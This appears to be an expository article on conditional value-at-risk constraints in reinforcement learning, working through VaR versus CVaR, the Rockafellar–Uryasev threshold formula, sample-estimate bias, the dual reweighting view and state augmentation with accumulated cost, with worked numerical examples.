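# Conditional value-at-risk constraints in policy optimization

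## What a limit on conditional value-at-risk requires

A constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a safety requirement for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent also incurs costs, such as collisions, damage or lost money. Under a CVaR constraint, the average total cost of the agent's worst runs, for instance the worst 5%, must stay below a limit the user sets. The measure comes from finance, where R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced it in 2000 to manage large portfolio losses. Reinforcement learning already had a simpler constraint, a cap on the average cost over all runs, but that cap can hold even when a large share of the runs go badly.

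### Rewards, costs and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, and the agent picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Researchers often discount this sum, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The policy and environment are generally both random, so the return is random too. The ordinary goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

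In most current work the policy is a neural network. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, uses them to estimate how a slight change in each network parameter would affect the expected return, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that increases it. This makes actions that preceded good returns more probable. Many methods add a critic, a second learned function that predicts future return from a state and action. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) develop both kinds of method for CVaR limits. The version without a critic updates the policy after several complete episodes, while the versions with one can update it at every time step.

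Safety could enter this scheme as a penalty inside the reward, but then somebody has to decide how much reward a collision is worth. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that tuning this weight may cost too much, and that a weight fixed in advance can leave the policy unsafe or the task too hard to learn. The constrained Markov decision process sidesteps the exchange rate by keeping two signals apart. Each step yields a reward and, separately, a cost c. The cost return of an episode is

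Z = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where γ may equal 1 if episodes are finite, and may differ from the discount on the reward. The standard constraint is an expected-cost limit, E[Z] ≤ d, for a limit d that the user supplies. A CVaR constraint leaves all of this in place and changes only what the user compares with d.

### VaR and CVaR of a cost

Let the tail fraction ε be the share of worst episodes that counts, say 0.05. The value-at-risk (VaR) of the cost return is the smallest number that Z exceeds with probability at most ε:

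VaR(Z) = min{ z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ 1 − ε }.

With ε = 0.05, this is the 95th percentile of cost. Finance papers usually express this as a confidence level, α = 0.95, but some reinforcement-learning papers use α for the tail fraction, so its meaning can differ between papers.

CVaR is the average of Z over the worst ε of episodes. When Z has a continuous distribution, this is the expected cost given that the cost reaches the VaR. That definition can fail when Z takes separate values with positive probability, as it does whenever the cost counts collisions. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) illustrates the correct calculation with six equally likely losses, valued 1 to 6. For ε = 1/3, the tail consists of 5 and 6, and CVaR is 5.5. For ε = 5/12, those two outcomes fill only 4/12 of probability, and the missing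 1/12 has to come from the outcome 4. That outcome has probability 2/12, so half of it belongs to the tail. The weights are then 1/5 on the 4 and 2/5 each on the 5 and the 6, and CVaR is 5.2. Averaging every outcome from the VaR upwards would incorrectly give 5, and averaging only those strictly above it would incorrectly give 5.5.

In general, with v for the VaR,

CVaR(Z) = (1/ε) · ( E[Z · 1{Z > v}] + (ε − P(Z > v)) · v ),

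where 1{Z > v} equals 1 if the cost exceeds v and 0 otherwise. The first term collects everything above the VaR, and the second tops the tail up to exactly ε with as much of the outcome v as it needs. An equivalent description is that CVaR averages the VaR over all tail fractions from 0 to ε, from which it follows that CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same ε. (A further expression, as the minimum over one extra variable, is what makes training practical, and the next section takes it up.) Splitting the outcome looks like pedantry, but without it the measure would jump as ε changes, whereas CVaR moves continuously.

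### What an average permits

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a CVaR-constrained learning algorithm, gives an example of a policy that meets a limit on expected cost but exceeds that limit in most episodes. An episode has two time steps. At each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, for neither. The limit on the expected cost is 1.95. The policy moves with probability 0.9 at each step, which the paper gives as the approximate result of a standard method for such constraints. The total cost of an episode is then 2 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01. The mean is 1.8, which is within the limit, but 81% of episodes cost more than 1.95.

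A more exact optimizer would make this worse. Reward and cost coincide here, so the best policy under the expected-cost limit has a mean cost right at the limit of 1.95. No episode contains more than two moves, so at least 95% of episodes must then cost 2.

If the limit applies to CVaR with ε = 0.1, the policy fails, because episodes that cost 2 fill the worst tenth and CVaR is 2. To pass, it can make two moves in at most 9.5% of episodes, which brings CVaR down to the limit: (0.095 × 2 + 0.005 × 1)/0.1 = 1.95. The best it can do is to move once for certain and a second time with probability 0.095, for an expected reward of 1.095 where the original policy earned 1.8. That is a large loss of reward for avoiding an excess of 0.05. The example shows how often episodes can exceed an expected-cost limit, but not by how much.

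For severity, other distributions are more telling. The table takes ε = 0.05 throughout.

| Cost of an episode | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 with probability 0.95, otherwise 24 | 5 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 with probability 0.04, otherwise 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1000 with probability 0.04, otherwise 0 | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| 10 with probability 0.06, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 |

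The first two rows have the same mean, so any expected-cost limit strict enough to reject the second policy also rejects the first. A CVaR limit of 10 rejects only the second. Under an expected-cost limit that both policies meet, a learner that maximizes reward will choose the erratic one whenever its reward is slightly higher. Yang and colleagues likewise object that an expected-cost limit leads to a preference for the higher-return policy, however variable its costs.

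In the third and fourth rows, a limit on expected cost could replace the CVaR limit. The ordinary episode has zero cost and the bad ones fit inside the tail, so CVaR is the mean divided by ε, and a CVaR limit of d is the same requirement as an expected-cost limit of εd. More generally, when costs are non-negative, holding the mean to εd guarantees a CVaR of at most d, because the tail alone contributes ε times the CVaR to the mean. But this limit on the mean is far too strict when routine operation has a cost. A CVaR limit of 10 accepts a policy whose cost is always 5, whereas the corresponding limit of 0.5 on the mean forbids it. The distinctive use of a CVaR limit is therefore in tasks where some cost is normal and the user wants to control how much worse the bad episodes get.

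Rockafellar (2007) argues in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that it seems "generally ridiculous" to require compliance only on average when the concern is the safety of a structure or the avoidance of bankruptcy. Averages suit long-run operation, where ups and downs can cancel. A worst-case limit caps every possible outcome, but it may leave no permissible choice, since no building withstands every conceivable earthquake. A CVaR limit lies between the two, because CVaR equals the mean at ε = 1 and approaches the worst case as ε shrinks towards 0.

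### What a percentile leaves out

A limit on VaR, VaR(Z) ≤ d, is equivalent to a chance constraint, which requires the probability that the cost exceeds d to be at most ε. Engineers often use this form. Its defect is that VaR can ignore the size of a rare disaster. In the table, disasters of size 10 and 1000 both give a VaR of 0, because each happens in only 4% of episodes, but the CVaR is 8 for the first and 800 for the second. If the probability rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the VaR jumps from 0 to the full size of the disaster, while the CVaR goes from 8 to 10 or from 800 to 1000.

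Sarykalin and colleagues give the financial example of a trader who sells options far from the current price without holding anything to cover them. The trader collects a premium nearly every time but very occasionally suffers an enormous loss, which VaR may not reflect. In one of their case studies, the portfolio with the best VaR had a maximum loss about 20% larger than that of the portfolio with the best CVaR. They also observe that a trader may well like VaR because he does not pay for the losses himself, while the owner of the firm, who does, will probably prefer CVaR.

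The theoretical form of the complaint is that VaR is not coherent. Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed coherence in the 1990s as a list of properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. Writing ρ(X) for the single number that stands in for a random cost X, Rockafellar's version of the list is:

- A cost that always equals C has ρ = C.
- If X is at most X′ in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(X′). This is monotonicity.
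- A weighted mixture of two costs has a risk no greater than the same mixture of their risks (convexity).
- If costs with ρ ≤ 0 come arbitrarily close to X, then ρ(X) ≤ 0 as well.
- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number. Rockafellar treats this scaling property as optional.

VaR is not convex. Given the scaling property, convexity is equivalent to subadditivity, ρ(X + X′) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(X′), which VaR can violate. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards in each episode, each causing a cost of 10 with probability 0.04. At ε = 0.05, each hazard has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 0.05. The VaR of the total cost is therefore 10, although the separate VaRs sum to 0. The CVaR is 8 for each hazard and 10.32 for the total, which is less than the sum of 16.

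CVaR satisfies every condition on the list. The mean and the worst case do too, so coherence is a modest standard; Rockafellar calls the mean "feeble" even though it is coherent. The mean plus some number of standard deviations fails monotonicity. For example, a cost that is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has mean 9 and standard deviation 3. With two standard deviations added, it scores 15, which is worse than a certain cost of 10, even though it never exceeds 10.

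Coherence is probably less useful in reinforcement learning than in portfolio selection. Its main practical benefit is that if each cost is a convex function of the decision, then so is its risk, and a solver can find the global optimum. But the cost return of a neural-network policy is not generally a convex function of the network's parameters, and Chow and colleagues prove only that their CVaR-constrained algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. CVaR is still sensitive to the size of disasters and still avoids abrupt jumps like the one between 4% and 6%, because neither property depends on convexity.

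### When the percentile is the better choice

Some failures do not vary in severity. Chow and colleagues recommend VaR where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, and Tangri and Calliess add margin calls in finance and the destruction of a physical component. Let Z be 1 if the failure happens and 0 if not, and let its probability p be below ε. The worst fraction ε of episodes then contains all the failures, so CVaR(Z) = p/ε. For d below 1, the constraint CVaR(Z) ≤ d is therefore equivalent to p ≤ εd. Setting ε = 0.05 and d = 0.2, for example, limits the failure probability to 1%. A chance constraint sets this limit directly with one parameter instead of two, which is easier to explain and check.

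VaR also has a statistical advantage. Its estimate does not depend on the size of losses beyond the percentile, so a few extreme outcomes cannot distort it. Sarykalin and colleagues acknowledge that VaR may perform better on new data when the tail is poorly modeled, and they advise against relying on CVaR without a good tail model. The warning applies to agents that train in simulators, because an error in how the simulator models rare crashes causes a proportional error in the estimated CVaR.

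Many people who want a chance constraint impose a CVaR limit instead. CVaR is at least as large as VaR, so any policy with CVaR(Z) ≤ d also keeps the probability of exceeding d at or below ε. Tangri and Calliess describe CVaR in this role as a "safe approximation" of the VaR constraint. However, a policy can meet the VaR limit without meeting the CVaR limit. With d = 9 and ε = 0.05, a policy with a cost of 1000 in 4% of episodes meets the VaR limit but far exceeds the CVaR limit. The approximation therefore allows fewer policies and may reduce the achievable reward. This is a drawback only if the user really is indifferent between exceeding d by 1 and exceeding it by 991.

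### The problem and what the user has to choose

The central problem can now be stated in one line. Over all policies π,

maximize E[reward return] subject to CVaR(Z) ≤ d,

with Z the cost return of a whole episode under π, seen from its start. Some methods, Yang and colleagues' among them, place the limit on the future cost from each state and action instead, which is a different requirement. Chow and colleagues state the whole-episode problem as minimizing one expected cost under a CVaR limit on another; with reward as negative cost, the two forms agree.

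A policy that meets the limit can still have individual episodes that cost more than the limit. If one episode in a thousand ends in a catastrophe that costs 100, when it would otherwise have cost nothing, the CVaR at ε = 0.05 rises by at most 2. The policy may also exceed the limit while the agent is still learning. Yang and colleagues concede that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly respect a safety constraint while it explores. The constraint therefore describes the policy that training is supposed to produce.

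Three things remain for the user to supply: the cost signal, ε and d.

The cost signal needs the most thought. A VaR limit depends only on whether an episode's total cost exceeds d, but under a CVaR limit the amounts matter, so the designer has to decide whether a collision is as bad as ten scrapes or a thousand. Multiplying every cost and d by the same factor leaves the constraint unchanged, but changing the ratios between costs can change which policies satisfy it. Separating cost from reward removed the need to weigh safety against performance, but CVaR introduces a need to weigh different kinds of harm against each other. Assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to every other step avoids this decision by treating all unsafe steps as equally bad.

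Whether to discount the cost is part of the same choice. Chow and colleagues discount the constrained cost in their CVaR problem, which they intend for financial and marketing uses. They leave it undiscounted in their chance-constrained problem because, they argue, a future threat in engineering is often as important as a present one. With γ = 0.99, a collision with a cost of 10 at step 500 adds only about 0.07 to the cost return, so a policy could meet a discounted limit by having its accidents late.

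The tail fraction ε sets how much of the distribution the limit covers. A smaller ε raises the CVaR of any given policy or leaves it unchanged, so with d fixed it is more cautious and leaves fewer policies to choose from. It also leaves less data in the tail. Of 1000 episodes, 50 lie in the tail at ε = 0.05 and 10 at ε = 0.01, so the estimates used in training are noisier at the smaller value. An ε chosen for a chance constraint may need to change when it is reused in a CVaR limit. In a credit-risk example that Sarykalin and colleagues cite, the CVaR at ε = 0.05 equalled the VaR at ε = 0.01, so a CVaR limit at 5% was as strict as a percentile limit at 1%. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) describes using several CVaR limits at different levels to shape a whole distribution of profits and losses, for instance a moderate cap on the worst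 fifth together with a looser one on the worst hundredth.

The limit d is in the units of the cost, and choosing it directly trades reward against tail cost. When the cost counts unsafe steps, Yang and colleagues suggest a d well below 1 to keep the agent away from harm and a d above 1 to allow it several unsafe interactions. If d is too low, no policy satisfies the limit. Chow and colleagues' theory assumes that at least one policy has a conditional value-at-risk strictly below d. In practice nobody knows beforehand whether such a policy exists, particularly when the environment is random enough to produce high-cost episodes whatever the agent does.

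## The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for the constraint

Checking CVaR(Z) ≤ d straight from the definition takes two steps: find the VaR, then average the costs beyond it. During training the policy keeps changing, so the VaR moves too, sometimes in jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a manuscript that appeared in print in 2000, replaced both steps with a minimization over a single number, the threshold variable ν:

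CVaR(Z) = min over ν of H(Z, ν), where H(Z, ν) = ν + E[(Z − ν)₊]/ε.

Here (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so (Z − ν)₊ is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds ν. The original proof assumed that the cost has a continuous distribution, but *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) dropped that assumption. Reinforcement learning needs the general version when the cost is a number of collisions, and for any finite batch of episodes, because the cost distribution is discrete in both cases.

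### Why the minimum is the CVaR

Suppose the owner of a robot sets aside a reserve ν for every episode and pays 1/ε times the normal price for any cost beyond it. H is then the expected bill. Raising the reserve by a small amount δ adds δ to the bill, but it also reduces the excess by δ whenever the cost Z is above ν, which saves δ · P(Z > ν)/ε on average. The increase lowers the expected bill as long as P(Z > ν) is greater than ε, so the expected bill is lowest when ν is the VaR, where the probability of exceeding the reserve has fallen to ε.

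The exact argument uses slopes. For one fixed cost z, the excess (z − ν)₊ falls with slope −1 until ν reaches z and stays at zero from there on. This is a convex function of ν. Averaging over episodes and adding ν preserve convexity, so H is convex and has no false local minima. Its slope is

- 1 − P(Z ≥ ν)/ε just to the left of ν,
- 1 − P(Z > ν)/ε just to the right.

The left and right derivatives of H at ν differ only when Z takes the value ν with positive probability, which gives H a kink at ν. Either derivative, or any number between them, is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches H at ν and never rises above it. Chow and colleagues use the left derivative, 1 − P(Z ≥ ν)/ε, to adjust ν during training.

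A convex function reaches its minimum where the left slope is at most zero and the right slope at least zero, which here means

P(Z > ν) ≤ ε ≤ P(Z ≥ ν).

The VaR satisfies both inequalities, the first by definition and the second because Z exceeds any smaller number with probability greater than ε. If every possible cost lies between a and b, then H decreases until ν reaches a and increases after ν passes b, so a search for a minimizing ν can stay between a and b.

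It remains to check the value at the minimum. With v for the VaR,

H(Z, v) = v + (E[Z · 1{Z > v}] − v · P(Z > v))/ε = (1/ε) · (E[Z · 1{Z > v}] + (ε − P(Z > v)) · v),

which is the general expression for CVaR from the previous section, including the term that tops the tail up to exactly ε. The formula therefore splits outcomes automatically. For the six equally likely losses with ε = 5/12, the VaR is 4 and the average excess over 4 is (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5, so H = 4 + 0.5/(5/12) = 5.2, as before. In the 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that the two cruder averages, over outcomes from the VaR upwards or strictly above it, have no such formula.

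### A small example, and a wrong threshold

Suppose the cost of an episode is 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, and ε = 0.2. Half of the worst fifth of episodes have cost 2 and half have cost 1, so CVaR is 1.5.

| ν | Average excess over ν | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only ν = 1, the VaR, gives the correct CVaR. At ν = 1.5, H counts the part of the tail that costs 1 as if it cost 1.5, so the result is the average of 2 and 1.5, which is 1.75. At ν = 0.5, the error instead arises because ordinary episodes outside the tail now have an excess too, and H multiplies that excess by five.

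H can overstate CVaR by much more when the threshold ν is too low than when it is too high. The overstatement is at most 1 for each unit by which ν is too high, but up to (1 − ε)/ε for each unit by which it is too low, which is 4 in this example and 19 at ε = 0.05.

With ε = 0.1 instead, H has its minimum value, 2, at every ν from 1 to 2. The VaR is 1, the lower end of this interval, but an algorithm that minimizes H could also stop at 1.7. Chow and colleagues call ν the "VaR parameter", but the minimizing ν is sure to be the VaR only when it is unique. Every minimizer gives the correct CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev also use the formula to explain why VaR can jump where CVaR changes smoothly. CVaR is the optimal value of a minimization problem and VaR is one of its solutions, and optimal values generally change more smoothly than solutions do when the problem changes.

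### Replacing the constraint

The limit CVaR(Z) ≤ d now has a minimization inside it, which looks like an obstacle to training. In fact the learner can treat ν as one more variable to choose:

maximize E[reward return] over π and ν, subject to H(Z, ν) ≤ d.

Chow and colleagues prove that the new problem is equivalent to the original. If a policy has CVaR(Z) ≤ d, pairing it with ν equal to its VaR gives H(Z, ν) = CVaR(Z) ≤ d, so the pair meets the new constraint. Conversely, if a pair has H(Z, ν) ≤ d, then CVaR(Z) ≤ H(Z, ν) ≤ d because CVaR is the minimum of H over all thresholds, so the policy meets the original constraint. Both problems therefore allow the same policies, and they have the same best policies because the reward does not depend on ν.

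*Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* had already extended the formula from objectives to constraints in finance. The 2002 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev proves the equivalence for any number of CVaR limits at once, each with its own tail fraction and threshold. The equivalence doesn't depend on the policy's internal structure, so it holds for neural networks.

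Another advantage of the formula in finance does not carry over to policy optimization. When losses are linear in the portfolio, the sampled version of H reduces to a linear program that standard software can solve. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume that the decision does not affect the probabilities of random events, and they call this assumption essential for the convexity that the linear program depends on. The assumption is reasonable for a small investor, whose trades do not move the market, but a policy changes the probabilities of the states its agent will meet. H remains convex in ν for each policy, but in general it is not jointly convex in the policy and ν.

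### Any threshold that works is a certificate

The second half of the proof implies that a policy is within the limit if H(Z, ν) ≤ d for some ν, which need not be the VaR. A badly chosen ν can lead to rejecting an acceptable policy, but never to accepting an unacceptable one, provided the expectation in H is exact.

Rearranging the constraint shows what a given ν demands:

E[(Z − ν)₊] ≤ ε(d − ν).

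For a fixed ν, this is an ordinary expected-cost limit in which the cost is the excess over ν. The left side cannot be negative, so ν can be at most d. At ν = d the right side is zero, and the constraint becomes a worst-case limit under which episodes that cost more than d must have probability zero. At ν = 0, with non-negative costs, it becomes E[Z] ≤ εd, the limit on the mean from the previous section, which is far too strict when routine operation has a cost. A policy satisfies the CVaR constraint if the inequality holds for at least one ν.

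The two-step task from Yang and colleagues shows how strongly reward depends on the threshold. Each of two moves earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is d = 1.95 with ε = 0.1.

| ν | What the policy must satisfy | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | average cost at most 0.195 | 0.195 |
| 0.9 | average excess over 0.9 at most 0.105 | 1.005 |
| 1 | average excess over 1 at most 0.095 | 1.095 |
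| 1.5 | average excess over 1.5 at most 0.045 | 1.09 |
| 1.95 | no episode above 1.95 | 1 |

The best policy under the CVaR limit earns a reward of 1.095, and only ν = 1 permits it. Setting ν too high by 0.5 reduces the reward by 0.005, while setting it too low by 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.09. If ν must be fixed in advance, a high guess is therefore better than a low one, but a learner that adjusts ν along with the policy can do better than either.

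The certificate can also be misleading about how close a policy is to the limit. Rockafellar and Uryasev add to their theorem that CVaR equals the limit whenever H does, but this is too strong as stated. Suppose d = 2, ε = 0.2, and the best policy has the cost distribution from the earlier example, where the cost is 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1. This policy with ν = 2 solves the new problem and puts H exactly at the limit, yet its CVaR is only 1.5. Once the inequality holds, nothing in the constrained problem pushes ν towards the VaR, so finding a policy's actual CVaR requires minimizing H over ν separately.

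### Estimating H from episodes

With N sampled episodes whose costs are Z₁, …, Z_N, the natural estimate replaces the expectation by an average:

Ĥ(ν) = ν + (1/(Nε)) · Σ (Zᵢ − ν)₊.

If ν was fixed before the episodes ran, Ĥ(ν) equals H(Z, ν) on average, which is at least the CVaR, so any bias is on the cautious side. If ν is instead chosen to minimize Ĥ on those same episodes, the estimate is usually too low on average. When Nε is a whole number, this estimate is the average of the Nε highest episode costs in the batch. Let ν* be a true minimizer of H. In every batch, the minimum of Ĥ is at most Ĥ(ν*), and the average of Ĥ(ν*) over batches is H(Z, ν*) = CVaR(Z). The average of the minimum therefore cannot exceed the CVaR.

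In the example with costs of 1 and 2, ε = 0.2 and a CVaR of 1.5, suppose each batch has ten episodes. The fitted estimate is then the average of the two highest costs. About 35% of batches contain no episode that costs 2, so the estimate is 1. About 39% contain exactly one, which gives 1.5, and the remaining 26% contain two or more, which gives 2. The mean estimate is about 1.46. With ν fixed at 1, the mean would be exactly 1.5, because a batch with three episodes that cost 2 would give an estimate of 2.5. Refitting moves ν to 2 in such a batch and lowers the estimate to 2, so the high estimates no longer fully offset the low ones.

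The first experiment of Rockafellar and Uryasev is consistent with this bias, though they do not discuss it. They built portfolios from three assets with normally distributed returns, for which the exact minimum CVaR is known, and fitted the portfolio and ν to the same 1000 to 20,000 samples. With samples from an evenly spread deterministic sequence, all 15 estimated CVaRs were below the exact value. The worst, for ε = 0.01 and 1000 samples, was about 8% too low, and with 20,000 samples no estimate was more than 0.6% too low. With ordinary pseudo-random samples, 9 of the 15 were too low. Fitting the portfolio adds to the bias by the same argument, since the optimizer favors portfolios whose tail losses happen to be small in the sample. Training a policy repeatedly on one batch of episodes causes the same bias.

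The bias disappears as the sample grows. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* credits Carlo Acerbi and colleagues with a proof that sample estimates converge to CVaR. For a final check on a trained policy, a simple remedy is to choose ν on one batch and compute Ĥ on a fresh one. The result then does not understate the risk on average, however poor the choice of ν, though it still can on any single batch.

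### CVaR as the worst reweighting of episodes

CVaR is also a maximum. Give each possible episode a weight w that multiplies its probability, and require that no weight is negative, that none is above 1/ε, and that the new probabilities sum to 1. Then

CVaR(Z) = max over w of E[wZ], subject to 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/ε and E[w] = 1.

To reach the maximum, assign the full weight of 1/ε to the costliest episodes until the reweighted probabilities sum to 1. The result is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. In the running example, a weight of 5 raises the probability of a cost of 2 from 0.1 to 0.5. The remaining probability of 0.5 goes to a cost of 1, so the average is 1.5.

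The link to H takes one line. For any permitted weights and any ν,

E[wZ] = ν + E[w(Z − ν)] ≤ ν + E[(Z − ν)₊]/ε = H(Z, ν),

where the inequality holds because w(Z − ν) is never more than (Z − ν)₊/ε. Every reweighting therefore gives a lower bound on CVaR, every threshold gives an upper bound, and the two meet at the CVaR. One reweighting with an average above d proves that a policy violates the limit, just as one threshold with H ≤ d proves that it complies.

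Ni and Lai, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with φ-Divergence-Risk*, use this dual form to connect risk with robustness to errors in a model of the environment. The constraint CVaR(Z) ≤ d requires the mean cost to stay within d under every permitted reweighting. With ε = 0.05, a policy that meets the constraint in a simulator keeps its mean cost within d in any environment where no episode is more than twenty times as likely as in the simulator. If a type of crash happens in 0.1% of simulated episodes, the guarantee allows for it to happen in up to 2% of real ones. A limit on expected cost corresponds to a maximum weight of 1, so it gives no such margin.

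The guarantee bounds the mean cost in the altered environment but not the CVaR there. It also doesn't cover accidents that never occur in the simulator, because their probability is zero and multiplying it by twenty leaves it at zero. The factor of twenty applies to whole episodes, and small errors in the model can compound over the steps of an episode. If every transition on the way to a crash is 10% more likely in reality than in the simulator, a crash that takes 32 steps is more than twenty times as likely. However, the constraint is in one way stricter than robustness to a wrong model requires, because the worst reweighting can also change the probabilities of the policy's own random actions.

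Other limits on the reweighting produce other risk measures. Ni and Lai study the risk measures that come from limiting a φ-divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Capping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln w under the new probabilities, at ln(1/ε) gives the entropic value-at-risk. Weights of at most 1/ε always satisfy that cap, so entropic value-at-risk takes the worst case over a larger set than CVaR does. It is therefore never below CVaR at the same ε, and a limit on it is a stricter constraint.

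### The family with an extra variable

The trick of adding a threshold works for more than CVaR. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, consider risk measures of the form

ρ(Z) = min over ν of ν + E[g(Z − ν)].

Under suitable conditions on g, these are the optimized certainty equivalents, for which Lee and colleagues cite a definition by Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle. The function g sets the penalty or credit for ending an episode above or below the reserve. CVaR has g(x) = (x)₊/ε, which adds 1/ε for each unit of excess and subtracts nothing when part of the reserve goes unused. With g(x) = x, the unused part is subtracted in full, ν cancels out and ρ is the mean. With g(x) = eˣ − 1, ν and ρ both equal ln E[e^Z]. This is the entropic risk measure, which gives very large costs much more weight than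 CVaR does.

The equivalence proof for constraints used only the fact that CVaR is a minimum over the threshold ν, attained at some value of ν. The proof therefore applies to the whole family, and Lee and colleagues adapt the version by Chow and colleagues to their own constraints. An algorithm that learns both a policy and a threshold can in principle switch from CVaR to another member of the family by changing g.

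Lee and colleagues apply these measures to the rewards of individual time steps rather than to the episode's total. For a fixed ν, their constraint is an expected sum of modified per-step rewards, which existing reinforcement-learning algorithms can handle directly. Episode-level CVaR is harder to fit into those algorithms because (Z − ν)₊ depends on the cost of the whole episode and does not split into independent per-step terms.

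## Adding the cost so far to the state

The harm from one more unit of cost depends on how much the agent has already incurred. Another unit adds nothing to the excess (Z − ν)₊ while the total stays below ν, but counts in full beyond ν. A policy that depends only on the environment's current state cannot respond differently to these two cases unless the state records past costs. The standard remedy is to give the policy an extra input that tracks the cost so far.

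### What a policy loses without it

Suppose an episode begins with an event outside the agent's control that has a cost of 2 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. The agent then chooses once between "fast", which has reward 1 and cost 1, and "cautious", which has reward 0 and cost 0. The user sets ε = 0.2 and d = 1.5.

A policy that depends on the first cost can go fast when that cost is 0 and be cautious when it is 2. The total cost is then 2 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9. This is the cost distribution from the previous section's example, so CVaR is 1.5, exactly the limit. The expected reward is 0.9. The policy can't go fast more often without exceeding the limit, because going fast with probability q after a cost of 2 would raise CVaR to 1.5 + 0.5q.

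Now suppose the policy cannot see the first cost. All it can do is go fast with some fixed probability p.

| Episode | Probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| First cost 2, then fast | 0.1p | 3 |
| First cost 2, then cautious | 0.1(1 − p) | 2 |
| First cost 0, then fast | 0.9p | 1 |
| First cost 0, then cautious | 0.9(1 − p) | 0 |

The first two rows fill half of the tail and contribute 0.3p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.1p. The last two rows, taken in order of decreasing cost, fill the other half and contribute 0.9p if p is at most 1/9. CVaR is then (0.2 + 0.1p + 0.9p)/0.2 = 1 + 5p, which stays within 1.5 only if p ≤ 0.1. For p above 1/9, CVaR is 1.5 + 0.5p, which is too high. The blind policy therefore earns at most 0.1, a ninth of what the other policy earns.

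If the limit were on expected cost, observing the first cost would not help the policy. The mean cost is 0.2 plus the overall probability of going fast, and the expected reward equals that probability, so it does not matter in which episodes the policy goes fast.

### With the threshold fixed, an ordinary decision process

In principle a policy could depend on everything that has happened in the episode. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that one extra number is enough. ("Average-Value-at-Risk" is another name for CVaR.) They treat CVaR as the objective to minimize and start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The order of the two minimizations, over the policy and over ν, doesn't matter, so

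min over π of CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + (1/ε) · min over π of E[(Z − ν)₊] }.

For a fixed ν, the inner problem is to minimize an ordinary expectation. Bäuerle and Ott add to the state how much more cost can accrue before the total exceeds ν. The inner problem then becomes a standard Markov decision process whose only cost is the amount by which the final total exceeds ν. Dynamic programming can solve it by working backwards from the last step, computing the best value of each state from the values of the states that can follow. An outer search then finds the best ν. The proof assumes that costs are non-negative and bounded, along with technical conditions that ensure a best action always exists.

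One backward pass computes the inner minimum for every starting allowance, so the outer search only has to compare the results. It has to compare all of them because, although H is convex in ν for each policy, the lowest of several convex curves generally isn't convex. For example, with ε = 0.1, a policy that always costs 5 has a CVaR of 5, and one that costs 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0 has a CVaR of 10. If these are the only two policies, the lower of their H values is 10 at ν = 0, 12 at ν = 4 and 5 at ν = 5. A search that starts at 0 and only moves downhill never leaves the second policy, whose CVaR is twice that of the first.

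The reduction also works for a constraint. For a fixed ν, the limit E[(Z − ν)₊] ≤ ε(d − ν) from the previous section becomes a standard expected-cost limit on the augmented state. Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott for the claim that a CVaR-constrained problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the time step, the current state and the accumulated cost. They also say this policy is deterministic, but under a constraint the best policy may need to randomize. In the earlier task with two optional moves, a deterministic policy can make at most one move and earns 1, while the best policy randomizes its second move to meet the limit exactly and earns 1.095.

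### The augmented process step by step

Chow and colleagues build the process for the constrained problem using s, the remaining allowance, and λ, the multiplier that sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

1. The episode starts with s = ν.
2. At each step the policy sees the environment's state and s, and picks an action. The agent earns its reward as usual. If the step costs c, the allowance becomes (s − c)/γ.
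3. When the episode ends, the agent pays λ(−s)₊/ε, which is zero if any allowance is left.

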